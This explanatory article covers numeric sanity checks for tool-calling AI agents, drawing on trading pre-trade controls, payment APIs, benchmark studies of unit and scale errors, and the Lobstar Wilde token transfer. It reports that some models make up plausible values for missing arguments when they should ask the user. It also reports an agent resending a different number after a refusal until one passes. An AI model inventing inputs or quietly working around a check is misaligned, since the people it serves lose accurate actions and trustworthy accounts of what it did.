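# Numeric sanity checks for AI agents that call tools, and what trading controls teach about them

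## Tool calls, numeric arguments and pre-trade checks

A numeric sanity check automatically tests whether a number is plausible before software acts on it. Brokers and exchanges have run such checks on orders for decades, partly to catch fat-finger errors, which are mistaken orders or payments caused by wrong manual input. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as sending money or changing a setting, by filling in the inputs of other programs. Agents now need similar checks because some of those inputs are numbers, and a number can have the right form and still be a hundred times too large.

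### The path of a tool call

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema, which formally describes the arguments the tool accepts and their types. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives a value for each argument. Other software then executes the request. *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." A check can therefore go between writing the request and running it.

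OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* lists issuing refunds among its example tools and describes tool calling in five steps. The application sends the model the user's request and the available tools. The model returns a tool call. The application runs its own code with the arguments from that call, then sends the result back to the model. The model either answers the user or makes another call.

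Suppose a customer writes to a shop that part of an order never arrived and asks for $45.00 back. The shop's agent has a refund tool that counts in cents. The model writes its call in JSON, a plain-text format for named values:

```json
{
  "name": "create_refund",
  "arguments": { "charge": "ch_7Q2", "amount": 4500 }
}
```

The application compares this with the schema, which requires text under "charge" and an integer under "amount". Both are there, so the code passes the request to the payment processor and the customer gets $45.00.

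If the amount is 45 instead, the customer gets 45 cents, and if it is 450000, the customer gets $4,500. Both values are integers, so both pass the schema, as 4500 did.

Real refund tools look much like this one. In *Create a refund*, the payment processor Stripe defines the amount as a positive integer in the smallest unit of the currency. Stripe also won't refund more than remains of the original charge. The call for 450000, or $4,500, therefore fails if the customer paid $60, but goes through if the customer paid $5,000 for office furniture and only one lamp was missing. The call for 45, or 45 cents, goes through in either case because the limit doesn't catch amounts that are too small.

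Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets an agent discover and call tools from many companies. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires every server that offers tools to validate all inputs, and it gives "value out of range" as an example of an error to report to the model. It leaves the range to whoever builds the tool. One of its sample schemas, for a tool that adds two numbers, sets no limits on either number.

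Model providers have made the schema step much stricter, but only about argument types. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a mode that restricts the model's output during generation so that every argument has the right type. In the guide's example, a booking tool needs the number of passengers as an integer. Without strict mode, the model might write the word "two", or the digit 2 as text, and break the program. Strict mode ensures that the argument is an integer, but no schema can check whether it matches the number of people actually travelling.

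JSON Schema, the language in which developers write schemas, has keywords for a minimum and a maximum, but strict mode does not enforce them. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists numerical limits as unsupported, and a request that contains them returns an error. Most of the helper libraries around the service avoid the error by removing the limit from the schema and copying it into the argument's text description. According to Anthropic, some of those libraries then test the finished answer against the original schema. So a developer who writes "maximum 10000" may have written a check or may only have given the model some advice, depending on whether code on the developer's side tests the answer afterwards. For very small ranges, a developer can instead list every permitted value, which strict mode does support. The booking example does this for passenger counts from 1 to 10, but it would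 be impractical for refunds in cents.

### Scale errors, unit errors and field errors

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on where agents fail, repeats a list of seven recurring errors in tool use. The list separates wrong argument types from wrong argument values. Strict schemas deal with the wrong types. The wrong values that matter for numbers are mostly of the following kinds.

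A scale error is a number that is wrong by a power of ten. Writing 450000 instead of 4500, for example, makes a refund a hundred times too large.

A unit error is a number that would be right in a different unit or currency from the one the tool assumes. In the refund example, 45 would be correct if the tool took amounts in dollars.

A field error is a correct number in the wrong argument. If the customer's order number is 88213 and the model puts it under "amount", which is in cents, the shop refunds $882.13. OpenAI's guide advises against making the model fill in anything the application already knows, which happens to prevent some of these errors. Its example is a refund function that takes no arguments because ordinary code supplies the order number.

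The definitions overlap. The 45 is also wrong by a factor of a hundred, so it looks like a scale error, and a test for extra or missing zeros might well catch it, but only because a dollar is a hundred cents. If a tool takes weights in kilograms and the agent enters 150 for a patient who weighs 150 pounds, the entry is too high by a factor of about 2.2. That mistake is much harder to notice, and it may matter a great deal if the next program calculates a dose from it. The causes also differ, since an extra zero may be a slip in a single call, whereas a misunderstanding about units is likely to recur in every call until someone corrects the tool's description.

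In all of these cases a correct number existed somewhere, but sometimes there is none. Albayaydh and colleagues report that in NoisyToolBench, a 2024 test with deliberately unclear instructions, models tended to make up a plausible value for a missing argument when they should have asked. For example, a customer may request "a partial refund" without naming an amount, but the tool still needs an integer.

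### Decimal marks and base units

In the United States and Britain, 1,234 means one thousand two hundred and thirty-four, and 1.234 is slightly more than one. In Germany and many other countries, the meanings are reversed. JSON numbers use a point as the decimal mark and have no thousands separator, so the model must work out which convention an invoice follows before it writes the argument. A wrong guess makes the argument a thousand times too large or too small.

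Some tools take amounts as text, but a misread separator can still produce the wrong amount. A PayPal refund request, for example, carries a value such as "1.00" and a currency code such as "USD". PayPal's published pattern for money values accepts a decimal point and no comma, so "1,234" fails. But "1.234" passes, even if it was copied from a German invoice, where it means 1,234 euros. The pattern allows three digits after the point because some currencies, such as the Tunisian dinar, divide into thousandths.

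Other systems avoid decimals by counting in a base unit, the smallest unit they recognise. For dollars that is the cent. For ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, it is the wei, and one ether is 10<sup>18</sup> wei, so the zeros are easy to miscount. Whole numbers avoid the rounding problems of decimal fractions, but an amount can't be interpreted without knowing its unit. An agent that issues a $45 refund has to send "45.00" to PayPal but 4500 to Stripe. If it sends 45 to each, the PayPal customer gets $45 and the Stripe customer gets 45 cents.

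The agent also can't multiply every amount by 100, because the multiplier depends on the currency. According to Stripe's *Supported currencies*, a charge of 10 US dollars needs the value 1000, while a charge of 10 Japanese yen needs the value 10, because the yen has no smaller unit. In *Currency codes*, from the payment processor Adyen, 10 Bahraini dinars is 10000, because the dinar has three decimals.

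Some currencies are exceptions. The Icelandic króna no longer has decimals, but Stripe still requires two decimal places, always zeros, so that older software keeps working. A charge of 5 krónur is therefore sent as 500. The Ugandan shilling follows the same rule, yet Stripe also lists it among the currencies that need no multiplication, so a programmer or model that reads only that list will charge a hundredth of the intended amount. Stripe accepts charges in Hungarian forints with two decimals but pays out only whole forints. Rules also differ between processors. Stripe treats the Chilean peso as a currency without decimals, as the international standard for currency codes does, while Adyen warns that its own table differs from the standard for the peso and takes precedence, so the same integer can mean different amounts at the two companies.

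### Orders, notional value and pre-trade checks

A trading order is also a short message, with fields for what to trade, whether to buy or sell, and the quantity. A limit order adds the worst price the trader will accept. A market order has no price and trades immediately at the best prices available. This is risky because a large order keeps trading at worse and worse prices until the full quantity has traded.

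The notional value of an order is its value in money, which is the quantity multiplied by the price. An order for 100 shares at $50 has a notional value of $5,000. If the trader wants a $5,000 order but types 5,000 into the quantity field, the notional value is $250,000. This is the field error again, and each number is sensible on its own. A market order contains no price, so the software has to fetch a reference value, an independent figure to compare against, such as the share's last traded price.

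A pre-trade check is an automatic test that an order must pass before it reaches the market. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), published by the futures industry trade association FIA, describes several. One is a cap on the quantity of a single order, commonly called a "fat-finger" limit in the industry. Another limits how far an order's price can be from a reference price. FIA recommends similar limits at more than one point on an order's path to the market. The trader's own system enforces how much risk the trader is willing to take, the broker's system enforces the limits the broker has agreed with that customer, and the exchange adds a looser limit to protect the whole market.

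The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which Britain has kept in its own law, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to block orders outside set price limits, block orders of unusually large value or volume, and cap the number of messages they send. Value and volume need separate limits because the same number of shares can be worth very different amounts. An order for 5,000 shares is worth $1,000 at 20 cents a share and $2.5 million at $500 a share.

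### Hard blocks and soft blocks

An order that fails a check can trigger a hard block or a soft block. A hard block rejects the order, and the person or agent placing it cannot override the rejection. A soft block is a warning that they can override, typically by clicking to continue. FIA recommends that systems reject an order that would take a trader's position for the day over its limit, and it allows for warnings when the position is getting close.

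A hard block need not be final. Under the European Commission's regulation, a firm may submit an order that its own controls have stopped, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function verifies it and a designated individual authorises it. This arrangement is valuable mainly because it moves the decision to people who did not make the original mistake.

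The same block can be hard for an agent and soft for the person supervising it. Stripe's Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which lets agents work with its payment system, marks creating a refund as an action that needs human confirmation. This is a hard block for the agent, because it cannot confirm its own call. It is a soft block for the employee who sees the request, and its effectiveness depends on how carefully that employee checks the number. MCP itself is less strict than Stripe's server. It requires that servers "MUST" validate inputs but only recommends that there "SHOULD" be a human who can deny a call, so an application can comply with it and still let refunds run unattended.

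### How far an order resembles a tool call

A trading order and a tool call are both short structured messages. Software executes both quickly, without access to the sender's intent, and both may be hard to undo. If the two are similar enough, people who build agents can adopt controls that markets have already tested at considerable expense. FIA says its practices apply to artificial intelligence as well as to older technology, but it is writing about trading systems, which usually have access to a current price. A refund has no market price, so the closest reference value is the original charge, and many other tools have nothing as convenient.

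Tool actions also vary more than trades in how hard they are to undo. The payments company Fintoc deliberately gives agents no tool for certain actions. It makes an exception for refunds, which a business can cancel while they are pending, according to Fintoc's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*.

An agent may also respond to a refusal by trying again with a different number. The Model Context Protocol recommends passing input errors back to the model so that it can correct itself this way. Developers often want this, but the new number can pass the check and still be wrong. Suppose a customer paid $500 and is owed a refund of $45, and the processor takes amounts in cents. The model sends 450000, which the processor refuses because it is more than the customer paid. The model then drops a zero and sends 45000, and the customer receives $450.

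## How language models get scale, units and number formats wrong

A schema accepts a refund of 45, 4500 or 450000, so the amount refunded depends on how well the model converts what it has read into the number the tool expects. Researchers have tested models on several of these conversions, mostly with school-style word problems and translations and only occasionally with anything like a tool call. The results vary widely between models and between kinds of conversion, and a model that multiplies correctly can still drop a zero or a unit while working out its answer.

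### Powers of ten

A model that reads "8.23 × 10³ litres" has to interpret it as 8,230 litres and keep that value throughout the calculation. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested scientific notation and four other changes in how a quantity is written. A program generated 3,600 short problems with exact answers and rewrote each in up to three other ways, such as replacing 0.5 with 1/2, 12 with "twelve", or 2 m with 200 cm. The rewrites didn't change the quantity, so the model's answer should have stayed the same.

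Atta-Duncan ran five models whose weights anyone can download. Three were Qwen3.5 models, one with 4 billion parameters (learned values) and two with 9 billion, compressed to different levels (Q4 and Q8). The others were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4. The Qwen and Mistral models answered with reasoning mode off. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and "all versions" counts a problem as solved only if the model answered the standard wording and every rewrite correctly.

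| System | Standard wording | All versions | Scientific notation | Converted units | Written fractions | Percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3 | 96.3 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Q4 | 99.5 | 94.2 | 90.2 | 99.7 | 92.8 | 97.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Q8 | 99.5 | 93.5 | 88.6 | 99.9 | 91.0 | 98.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 98.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 98.7 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9 | 84.8 | 99.6 | 69.9 | 87.4 | 91.4 |

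The systems look almost equally reliable on the standard wording. When they have to get every phrasing right, GPT-OSS loses 1.5 points and Mistral loses 12.1. Some drop is unavoidable, because each extra phrasing is another chance to fail. A developer who tests an agent on only one tidy phrasing won't see the drop.

These scores are corrected. The original scoring program accepted 1.494e4 as a number but not 1.494 × 10^4, and the prompt didn't mention this. The program rejected 4,260 of the 5,000 answers to problems in scientific notation. When Atta-Duncan converted the notation and fixed a few other formatting details, 4,017 of the rejected answers turned out to be correct. Another 212 had no readable final answer, nearly all because the model had hit its length limit. The other 31 were wrong values, 2 of them off by a power of ten.

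These models read scientific notation well. Their low scores came almost entirely from the strict parser, the code that extracts the number from the answer. A tool with an equally strict parser would reject the call, which is inconvenient but fairly safe, since the model can resend the number in another form.

### Unit conversion

To convert a unit, a model has to notice that two units differ, recall the factor between them and apply it in the right direction. Mistral Small 4 solved 98.0% of the relevant problems in their standard wording but only 69.9% when the same quantities were given in smaller units. In one problem, the model had to give the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. It correctly worked out 3,630 centimetres but then answered 3,630 metres instead of 36.3.

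Of Mistral's 301 wrong answers to these problems, 265 differed from the right one by an exact power of ten, because the conversions were metric. The factor was 10 in 96 cases, 100 in 70 and 1,000 in 99. The strict parser did not cause these errors, because it could read all of these answers. An agent that was off by a factor of 100 when adding up three credits of 1,500 cents each would refund $4,500 instead of $45.

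Nearly all of Mistral's 265 errors came from two of the four problem types that involved units. It solved 44.3% of problems about the total length of repeated pieces and 61.0% of problems about part of a tank's capacity, but 98.0% of those that combined two volumes. The other four systems scored at least 97% on converted units overall, so this is a weakness of one model on certain tasks, and a short trial of that model could easily have missed it.

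A unit can also change partway through a longer piece of work. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) had 13 models finish partly worked solutions to school maths problems. Some of these solutions switched units midway but contained no arithmetic error. In one problem, the model has to work out how many hours Larry jogs in two weeks. The original solution reaches 240 minutes and converts this to 4 hours. The altered one stops at 14,400 seconds, which is the same length of time, so the model only has to convert it to hours.

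Average accuracy fell from 94.8% with the original beginnings to 86.2% with the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 100% to 98%, GPT-5.2 from 99% to 91%, GPT-4o-mini from 97% to 77% and the small Ministral 3B from 83% to 50%. The test used only 100 problems of this type per model, and only the drops for GPT-4o-mini and Ministral 3B were statistically significant.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also planted plain arithmetic mistakes, such as 42 + 14 = 54. These did more damage on average, but the larger models often caught them and recalculated. Models tended not to comment on unit changes. In one case GPT-4o-mini continued from a figure given in seconds and reported 9,600 seconds for a problem that asked for minutes.

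The scoring was harsh in that it marked a correct time in seconds wrong if the expected answer was in minutes, even though many of the questions, such as "How long will it take?", didn't specify a unit. This is probably the right standard for a tool call. If a model passes 9600, meaning seconds, to a tool that expects minutes, the tool will use 9,600 minutes, or nearly a week.

Agents that write code also get units wrong. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs for an asteroid-mining contest designed for expert teams, using models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. No program produced a valid solution. The researchers name inconsistent units as one of the main reasons, although they had warned the agents about units in the prompt. They don't count these errors, but one could easily arise because the contest gives thrust in newtons, which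 are defined in metres, and speed in kilometres per second. A program that combines the two without converting is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

### Base units

Many Ethereum tokens have 18 decimals, as ether does. To send 4.399312393802940721 LPT, for instance, the model must write 4399312393802940721. Others have fewer, such as the dollar-linked USDC, which has six.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *INTENT2TX*, tested 16 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on turning requests into Ethereum transactions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the requests by looking at real transactions from March 2025 to January 2026 and describing what a user might have asked for. The models had to reconstruct each transaction with the right contract (a program on the blockchain), function and arguments. The prompt listed the addresses of common tokens but not their decimals, and the required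 format took ether amounts in whole ether but token amounts in base units.

The models matched the original transaction on 0% to 6% of single-step requests when given only the request and the address list, and on 19% to 42% when the prompt included three similar past transactions. The examples probably revealed much of the answer, since Pan and colleagues selected them mainly by contract and function.

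Neither range is a rate of numeric error, because a wrong address, function or argument name also prevents a match, and some requests leave out information that the original transaction contains. For example, several of the swaps have a deadline exact to the second, so no model can fully match the transaction if the request omits the deadline.

Pan and colleagues therefore also ran the single-step transactions on a copy of the blockchain and compared the resulting balance changes, with a tolerance of 1%. By that measure, 19% to 62% of the transactions had the right effect without examples and 49% to 71% did with them, so many of the mismatches were evidently harmless.

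Three of the printed cases show how much the effects of numeric errors can differ. In the first, a user wants to exchange 0.0534 ether for at least "153.71M" units of an unnamed token. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a minimum ten times the one in the original transaction, but the request doesn't seem to match the original transaction either. If the token has the usual 18 decimals, the three amounts compare as follows.

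| Source of the minimum | Digits in base units | Amount in whole tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The request, correctly converted | 27 | 153.71 million |
| The original transaction | 28 | about 1,537 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29 | 15,371 million |

The most likely explanation is that Gemini 2.5 Flash misplaced the decimal point when it wrote the request, so the test question itself contains a scale error. If so, Haiku, which worked from the request, was off by a factor of 100, even though its answer differs from the original transaction by only a factor of 10. Manual spot checks of the requests evidently missed this error.

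The harm also depends on the direction of the error. The argument sets the minimum number of tokens the user will accept. If it is far too high, the exchange will almost certainly refuse the swap, and the user loses a fee and some time. A minimum that is ten times too low, as the request implied, lets the swap go through but removes most of the user's protection against a bad price.

In the second case, a user asked to send 15,107,747.49 SPELL, and Claude Opus 4.5 left off the last 0.49. This is wrong under an exact comparison, but the shortfall is only about three parts in a hundred million. In the same answer, the model correctly converted another amount with 18 decimal places.

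In the third case, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B wrote "0.015874411512787778" in a field that accepts only whole numbers. The software cannot encode that value, so the call fails before it reaches the blockchain. A type check catches this error but would accept both Haiku's extra zeros and Opus's missing fraction.

### Large-number words

Languages group large numbers differently. English has separate words for a thousand, a million and a billion, whereas Chinese has *wan* for ten thousand and *yi* for a hundred million. To translate 134 *yi* dollars into English, a model has to shift the decimal point and write 13.4 billion. An agent that reads a Chinese invoice and fills in an English-language payment form has to do the same conversion.

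Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, measured how well nine models translate numbers between English and Chinese, using text from real business documents. On average, the models correctly translated 81.9% of large-number expressions from English to Chinese and 78.0% from Chinese to English, compared with about 99% of ordinary decimals in each direction.

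One test sentence gives a company's revenue as more than $100 billion, its profit as $50 million, its total assets as $350 billion and its cash as $13.4 billion. Llama 3.1 8B gave the revenue as $10 billion, the assets as $35 billion and the cash as $3.4 billion. The larger Llama 3.1 70B got those three right but gave the profit as $500 million. The largest version, with 405 billion parameters, gave the assets as $3.5 trillion. All of these are scale errors by a factor of ten except the $3.4 billion, where the model dropped the leading digit.

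A larger model was not always more accurate in the full test either. Llama 3.1 8B got 87.3% of the large numbers right when translating from Chinese to English, while the 70B version got 82.7%, although the 70B version was clearly better in the other direction. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small model from a Chinese developer, had the best Chinese-to-English result, at 98.9%. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current models perform.

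Tang and colleagues also tried to reduce the errors. When they put the conversion rule in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B corrected the company's assets but turned its revenue into $1 trillion. A different method worked better for all three models they tried it on. A model paired the numbers in the original with those in the translation, and ordinary code then converted each pair to digits, compared them and corrected any that differed. This method still relied on a model to pair the numbers correctly.

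### Percentages and fractions

Some tools expect a 25% discount as 25 and others as 0.25, so a model that picks the wrong form makes a hundredfold error.

In Atta-Duncan's test, writing numbers as percentages instead of decimals barely lowered the systems' scores. The largest drop was 1.4 points, for one version of Qwen3.5-9B. Fractions such as 3/4 lowered scores more, by 6 to 8 points for the Qwen systems and 9.3 for Mistral, though GPT-OSS's score did not fall.

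The problems stated a percentage and had the model calculate with it, but an agent also has to decide which form to write for an argument called "discount". A model that is good at arithmetic can still choose the wrong form if the tool's description is unclear.

Translation can also invert a fraction. In Chinese, the denominator comes first, so "five sixths" is literally "of six parts, five". Tang and colleagues found that one model translated "five out of six unsafe signals" as six fifths of the signals. Across their nine models, the average success rate for fractions was 92.0% from English to Chinese and 81.1% from Chinese to English, though the second figure comes from only 23 examples.

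### Decimal commas and decimal points

In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested how well models calculate with numbers written in different conventions. They wrote each of 336 sums in six national formats, including the American 922,436.38, the continental European 922.436,38 and the Indian 9,22,436.38. The models could answer in any format, so the test did not measure whether they can write a number in the format a tool requires.

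In one of the sums, "922.436,38 + 4.359", the first number can only be in European format, so the second must mean 4,359 and the total is 926,795.38 in American notation. A model that reads the second number the American way gets 922,440.739. An invoice with a single amount of 4.359 may have no other number to reveal the format, and the agent then has to rely on the language, the currency or the sender's country.

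Reddy and colleagues report that accuracy fell substantially when the same arithmetic problems used less common number formats and scripts. They estimate that the American format accounts for 63% of the formatted numbers in the kind of text that models learn from, and the European format with points between the thousands for less than 7%.

The researchers also replaced the familiar digits with those of 20 other scripts, such as Devanagari and Thai. They concentrated on four large models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Average accuracy on the sums dropped by 66% to 87%, although the models could usually recognise the digits. When asked only to convert them into familiar ones, the models had average success rates from 77% to 92%.

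This suggests a simple precaution for an agent, which is to convert the number before calculating. Of the prompts Reddy and colleagues tried, the most effective listed the ordinary digit for each unfamiliar one.

### Unfamiliar currencies

Language models can get a maths word problem wrong when only the name of the currency changes. In *Lost in Cultural Translation*, Karim, Karim and colleagues (2026) adapted 1,198 school maths problems to six countries, including Haiti, Pakistan and Somalia. They replaced names, foods and currencies but left every number unchanged. Some of the 14 models treated 0.1 Haitian gourde as 1 gourde, although they handled 0.1 dollar correctly.

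The researchers suspect that gourde amounts with decimals were rare in the models' training data, because inflation has made fractions of a gourde useless. A tenth of a gourde is worth a small fraction of a US cent. The model may have replaced an odd price with one that looked more normal. If so, favoring plausible numbers can itself introduce errors, and an agent could likewise change an amount that is unusual but correct.

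Karim and colleagues attributed only 746 of 18,887 wrong answers (4.0%) to units or currency, compared with 54.7% to faulty reasoning and 34.5% to miscalculation. These shares are approximate because a language model helped sort the errors and people checked only 50 of them. The counts also include wrong answers to the original American problems.

The percentages show how the errors divide by type, not how often a model gets a currency wrong. The models were also fairly old, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o among the strongest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost as little as 0.3 points of accuracy on an adapted set, while the small Llama 3.1 8B lost up to 5.9.

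### Proposed causes inside the model

These studies measured models' answers but did not trace the calculations inside the models, so their explanations are still hypotheses. A common one involves tokens, the pieces that text is split into before a model processes it. GPT-4o receives 922,436.38 as five tokens (922, the comma, 436, the point and 38), while Gemini 2.5 Pro receives every digit separately. Splitting a number into many unfamiliar pieces may make it harder for a model to track each digit's place value.

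Reddy and colleagues found some support for this in their tests with other scripts. In their statistical model, each additional token per digit was associated with roughly 18% lower odds of a correct answer, after adjusting for the script, the operation and the length of the numbers. This is only a correlation, and the analysis left out Gemini 2.5 Pro and five of the scripts because their accuracy was too low to analyse. Atta-Duncan cites Singh and Strouse (2024), who found that the way software groups digits affects arithmetic, but notes that the test of rewritten problems did not vary the grouping and so can't show that the grouping caused any errors.

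Tokens are a poor explanation for the error in the carpenter's boards example, because Mistral got all the digits of 3,630 right and attached the wrong unit. Atta-Duncan says the pattern is consistent with a model that carries over the number and changes only the label, but does not claim to know what happens inside the model.

Skipping the working may also have contributed. Mistral's median answer to the unit problems was 11 tokens long, which leaves room for little more than the final line. The Qwen models wrote about 170 to 200 tokens and almost never made this mistake. But brevity can't be the whole cause, because Mistral was nearly as brief with scientific notation, at 18 tokens, and got 99.6% of those problems right.

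Another hypothesis is that models do worse with whatever was rare in their training text. It fits the results on number formats and gourdes, and possibly those on measurement systems. Atta-Duncan, Bui and colleagues (2025) varied the measurement system in questions about real-world facts and found that models used more computation for the less common systems. The extra computation takes time and money, but it doesn't mean the answer is wrong, and it may even be a good sign if it goes into a careful conversion.

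In tests by Tang and colleagues, the best model translated almost 99% of large numbers correctly in one direction. This makes it hard to accept their stronger claim that models of this type are suited to patterns in language and cannot really convert units.

### Results for newer models

Few of these findings come from recent models. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in any of the studies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. It gave eight models questions about spreadsheets, then altered the tables in twelve ways that left the correct answer unchanged. One alteration changed the scale of the numbers together with their unit labels, for example from dollars to thousands of dollars.

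The alterations led Claude Sonnet 5 to give wrong answers to 9.1% of the questions it had first answered correctly. The rate was 13.2% for GPT-5.5 and 37.0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the weakest model. These rates cover all twelve alterations, most of which have nothing to do with units, and the most damaging one added rows that the model should have ignored. The rates show that even a strong model can depend on how a table presents its data, but they don't measure how often it gets a scale wrong.

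Scale errors may be fairly rare when an agent gets its numbers from a well-labelled source. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) had agents look up company figures in a financial database and traced the 46 errors made by the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5. The agent had looked up the wrong period in 29 cases. They did not need a category for wrong scale, although a few such errors could be among the seven they labelled "other".

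## Well-formed numbers that refer to the wrong thing

A model can convert a figure correctly and still send the wrong amount because it chose the wrong figure. Suppose the shop's agent looks up a customer who is owed $45 for a missing lamp and finds an order total of $500. If it sends 50000, it has converted dollars to cents correctly but refunded the whole order. A test for extra zeros would miss this. In February 2026, an error of this sort led an agent called Lobstar Wilde to give away about 52 million cryptocurrency tokens.

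### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde on the OpenClaw framework. He gave it a wallet holding $50,000, an account on X (formerly Twitter) and access to trading services. He tells the story under his user name, pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*.

Strangers created a token named after the agent and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. When people begged the agent for money on X, it routinely bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token, sent them the tokens and posted something mocking.

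Then the agent stopped working. A tool name longer than 200 characters had got into its conversation, and the language model provider rejected every request that included it. OpenClaw normally shortens a long conversation by having the model summarise it, and just before that it prompts the agent to save anything important to disk. Both steps need a working model, so neither could run. Pash had to start a new session with an empty conversation.

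The agent's files survived, including its notes and personality description, but it no longer knew about the 52 million tokens because it had never written the balance to a file. Pash told it to catch up by reading its old conversations, where it picked up the habit of buying tokens for beggars. He doesn't explain why it didn't learn the balance from them too.

Soon afterwards, a user asked for 4 SOL (the currency of the Solana blockchain), then worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 of its token and only then checked its balance. It saw 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent them to the user.

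### The theory of a decimal slip

Some press reports gave another cause, a scale error by a factor of a thousand. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reported as fact that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent about 52,439,000. Oramas (2026), in *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User*, attributed the idea to an X user, who thought the agent had misunderstood data returned by other software.

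We can test the theory by calculating how many tokens the agent should have sent. Pash puts the purchase at about $300 in one place and 4 SOL in another, so $310 is a reasonable middle figure. The token's price is less certain, since reports valued the whole holding at either $250,000 or $441,000 at the time of the transfer. The middle row of the table shows the value required for the theory to be correct.

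| Value of the whole holding | Price per token | Tokens for $310 | Excess sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 0.48 cents | about 65,000 | about 800 times |
| $310,000 | 0.59 cents | 52,439 | 1,000 times |
| $441,000 | 0.84 cents | about 37,000 | about 1,400 times |

The theory's figure lies between the two reported ones, so the prices don't rule it out. They also show why people found it convincing, since the agent did send roughly a thousand times too much.

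The agent sent its entire holding, so a thousandfold slip could explain the transfer only if the intended amount was exactly a thousandth of the balance, which would be a remarkable coincidence. That explanation more likely arose because someone removed three zeros from the amount sent and noticed that the result was worth about 4 SOL.

Pash's account, in which the agent mistook its balance for the purchase, would hold even if the agent had also misread that balance of 52,439,000 as 52,439. Such a misreading could save the theory, since 52,439 would have looked about right for a $310 purchase.

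The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives a third explanation, that the agent misread a request for a donation. The entry's text is AI-generated, and its explanation doesn't fit the fact that the agent first bought about the right amount.

Pash's version is the most plausible of the three, but it is his own account of his project. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* repeats his explanation and mentions that traders wondered whether the incident was a publicity stunt. The attention made money, and by Pash's count the wallet held over $300,000 at the end of that day, mostly from trading fees.

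### Paper value and sale value

Reports of the loss range from $250,000 to $450,000. The agent put it at "a quarter million dollars" in a post quoted by ForkLog, while Pash used $450,000 in his headline. All of these figures are notional values based on a recent price, which was moving fast.

According to SolanaFloor, the recipient sold all the tokens within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, or 16% of the lower valuation and 9% of the higher one. Few people were waiting to buy, so a sale of that size pushed the price down as it went. The price later recovered, and SolanaFloor valued the same tokens at almost $550,000 when it published its report.

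Pash had paid for almost none of these tokens. He lost the chance to sell them, and he might not have got much more for them than the stranger did.

The choice of valuation hardly matters for a check on the transfer, because even $40,000 is about 130 times the intended gift. A spending cap could have caught the error, but only if it was applied to the tokens' dollar value.

### Reading the balance twice

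The agent needed the number of tokens it had just bought, which is the balance after the purchase minus the balance before it. If it bought 50,000 tokens, for example, the sum is:

52,439,000 − 52,389,000 = 50,000

Pash lists checking the balance before and after a transaction among the habits that protect people who run agents. This check also works for an agent that has lost its memory, because the first reading comes from the wallet. The agent doesn't need to know where the older tokens came from, or even that it has forgotten them.

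The usual checks would have let the transfer through. The amount was a positive number in the right unit, and it didn't exceed the wallet's balance, because the agent sent exactly that balance.

The subtraction can give the wrong result if something else changes the balance between the two readings. If a stranger sends the agent 10,000 tokens in that interval, the result is 10,000 too high. A wallet that strangers often send tokens to is exposed to this error. Where the trading service reports how many tokens a purchase delivered, that figure is better, and the subtraction can be used to check it.

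Ordinary code should probably handle all this. A purchase tool could take both balance readings itself and return only the difference, so the model never has to decide what each balance represents. A second pair of readings around the transfer would show whether the right amount had left the wallet, but only after the tokens were gone.

### Tracing a wrong value to its source

Researchers who classify tool-use errors would probably call a well-formed number that refers to the wrong thing a wrong argument value, an error type that Albayaydh and colleagues take from ToolScan, a 2024 study. The label is accurate but doesn't help a developer much, because it also covers a dropped zero and an invented amount, which need different remedies.

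Albayaydh and colleagues also describe a 2025 classification that is more specific about where an error begins. It separates errors in a tool's input, including missing and invented values, from errors in interpreting its output. Lobstar Wilde's mistake belongs in both categories, because the agent misinterpreted the wallet balance one tool returned and then gave the next tool a wrong input as a result.

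In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) try to identify the cause of each failure. Their scoring program starts from the visible failure and works back to the earliest step that could have caused it. If an agent picks the wrong tool and then fills in arguments to suit that tool, the program attributes the failure to the choice of tool.

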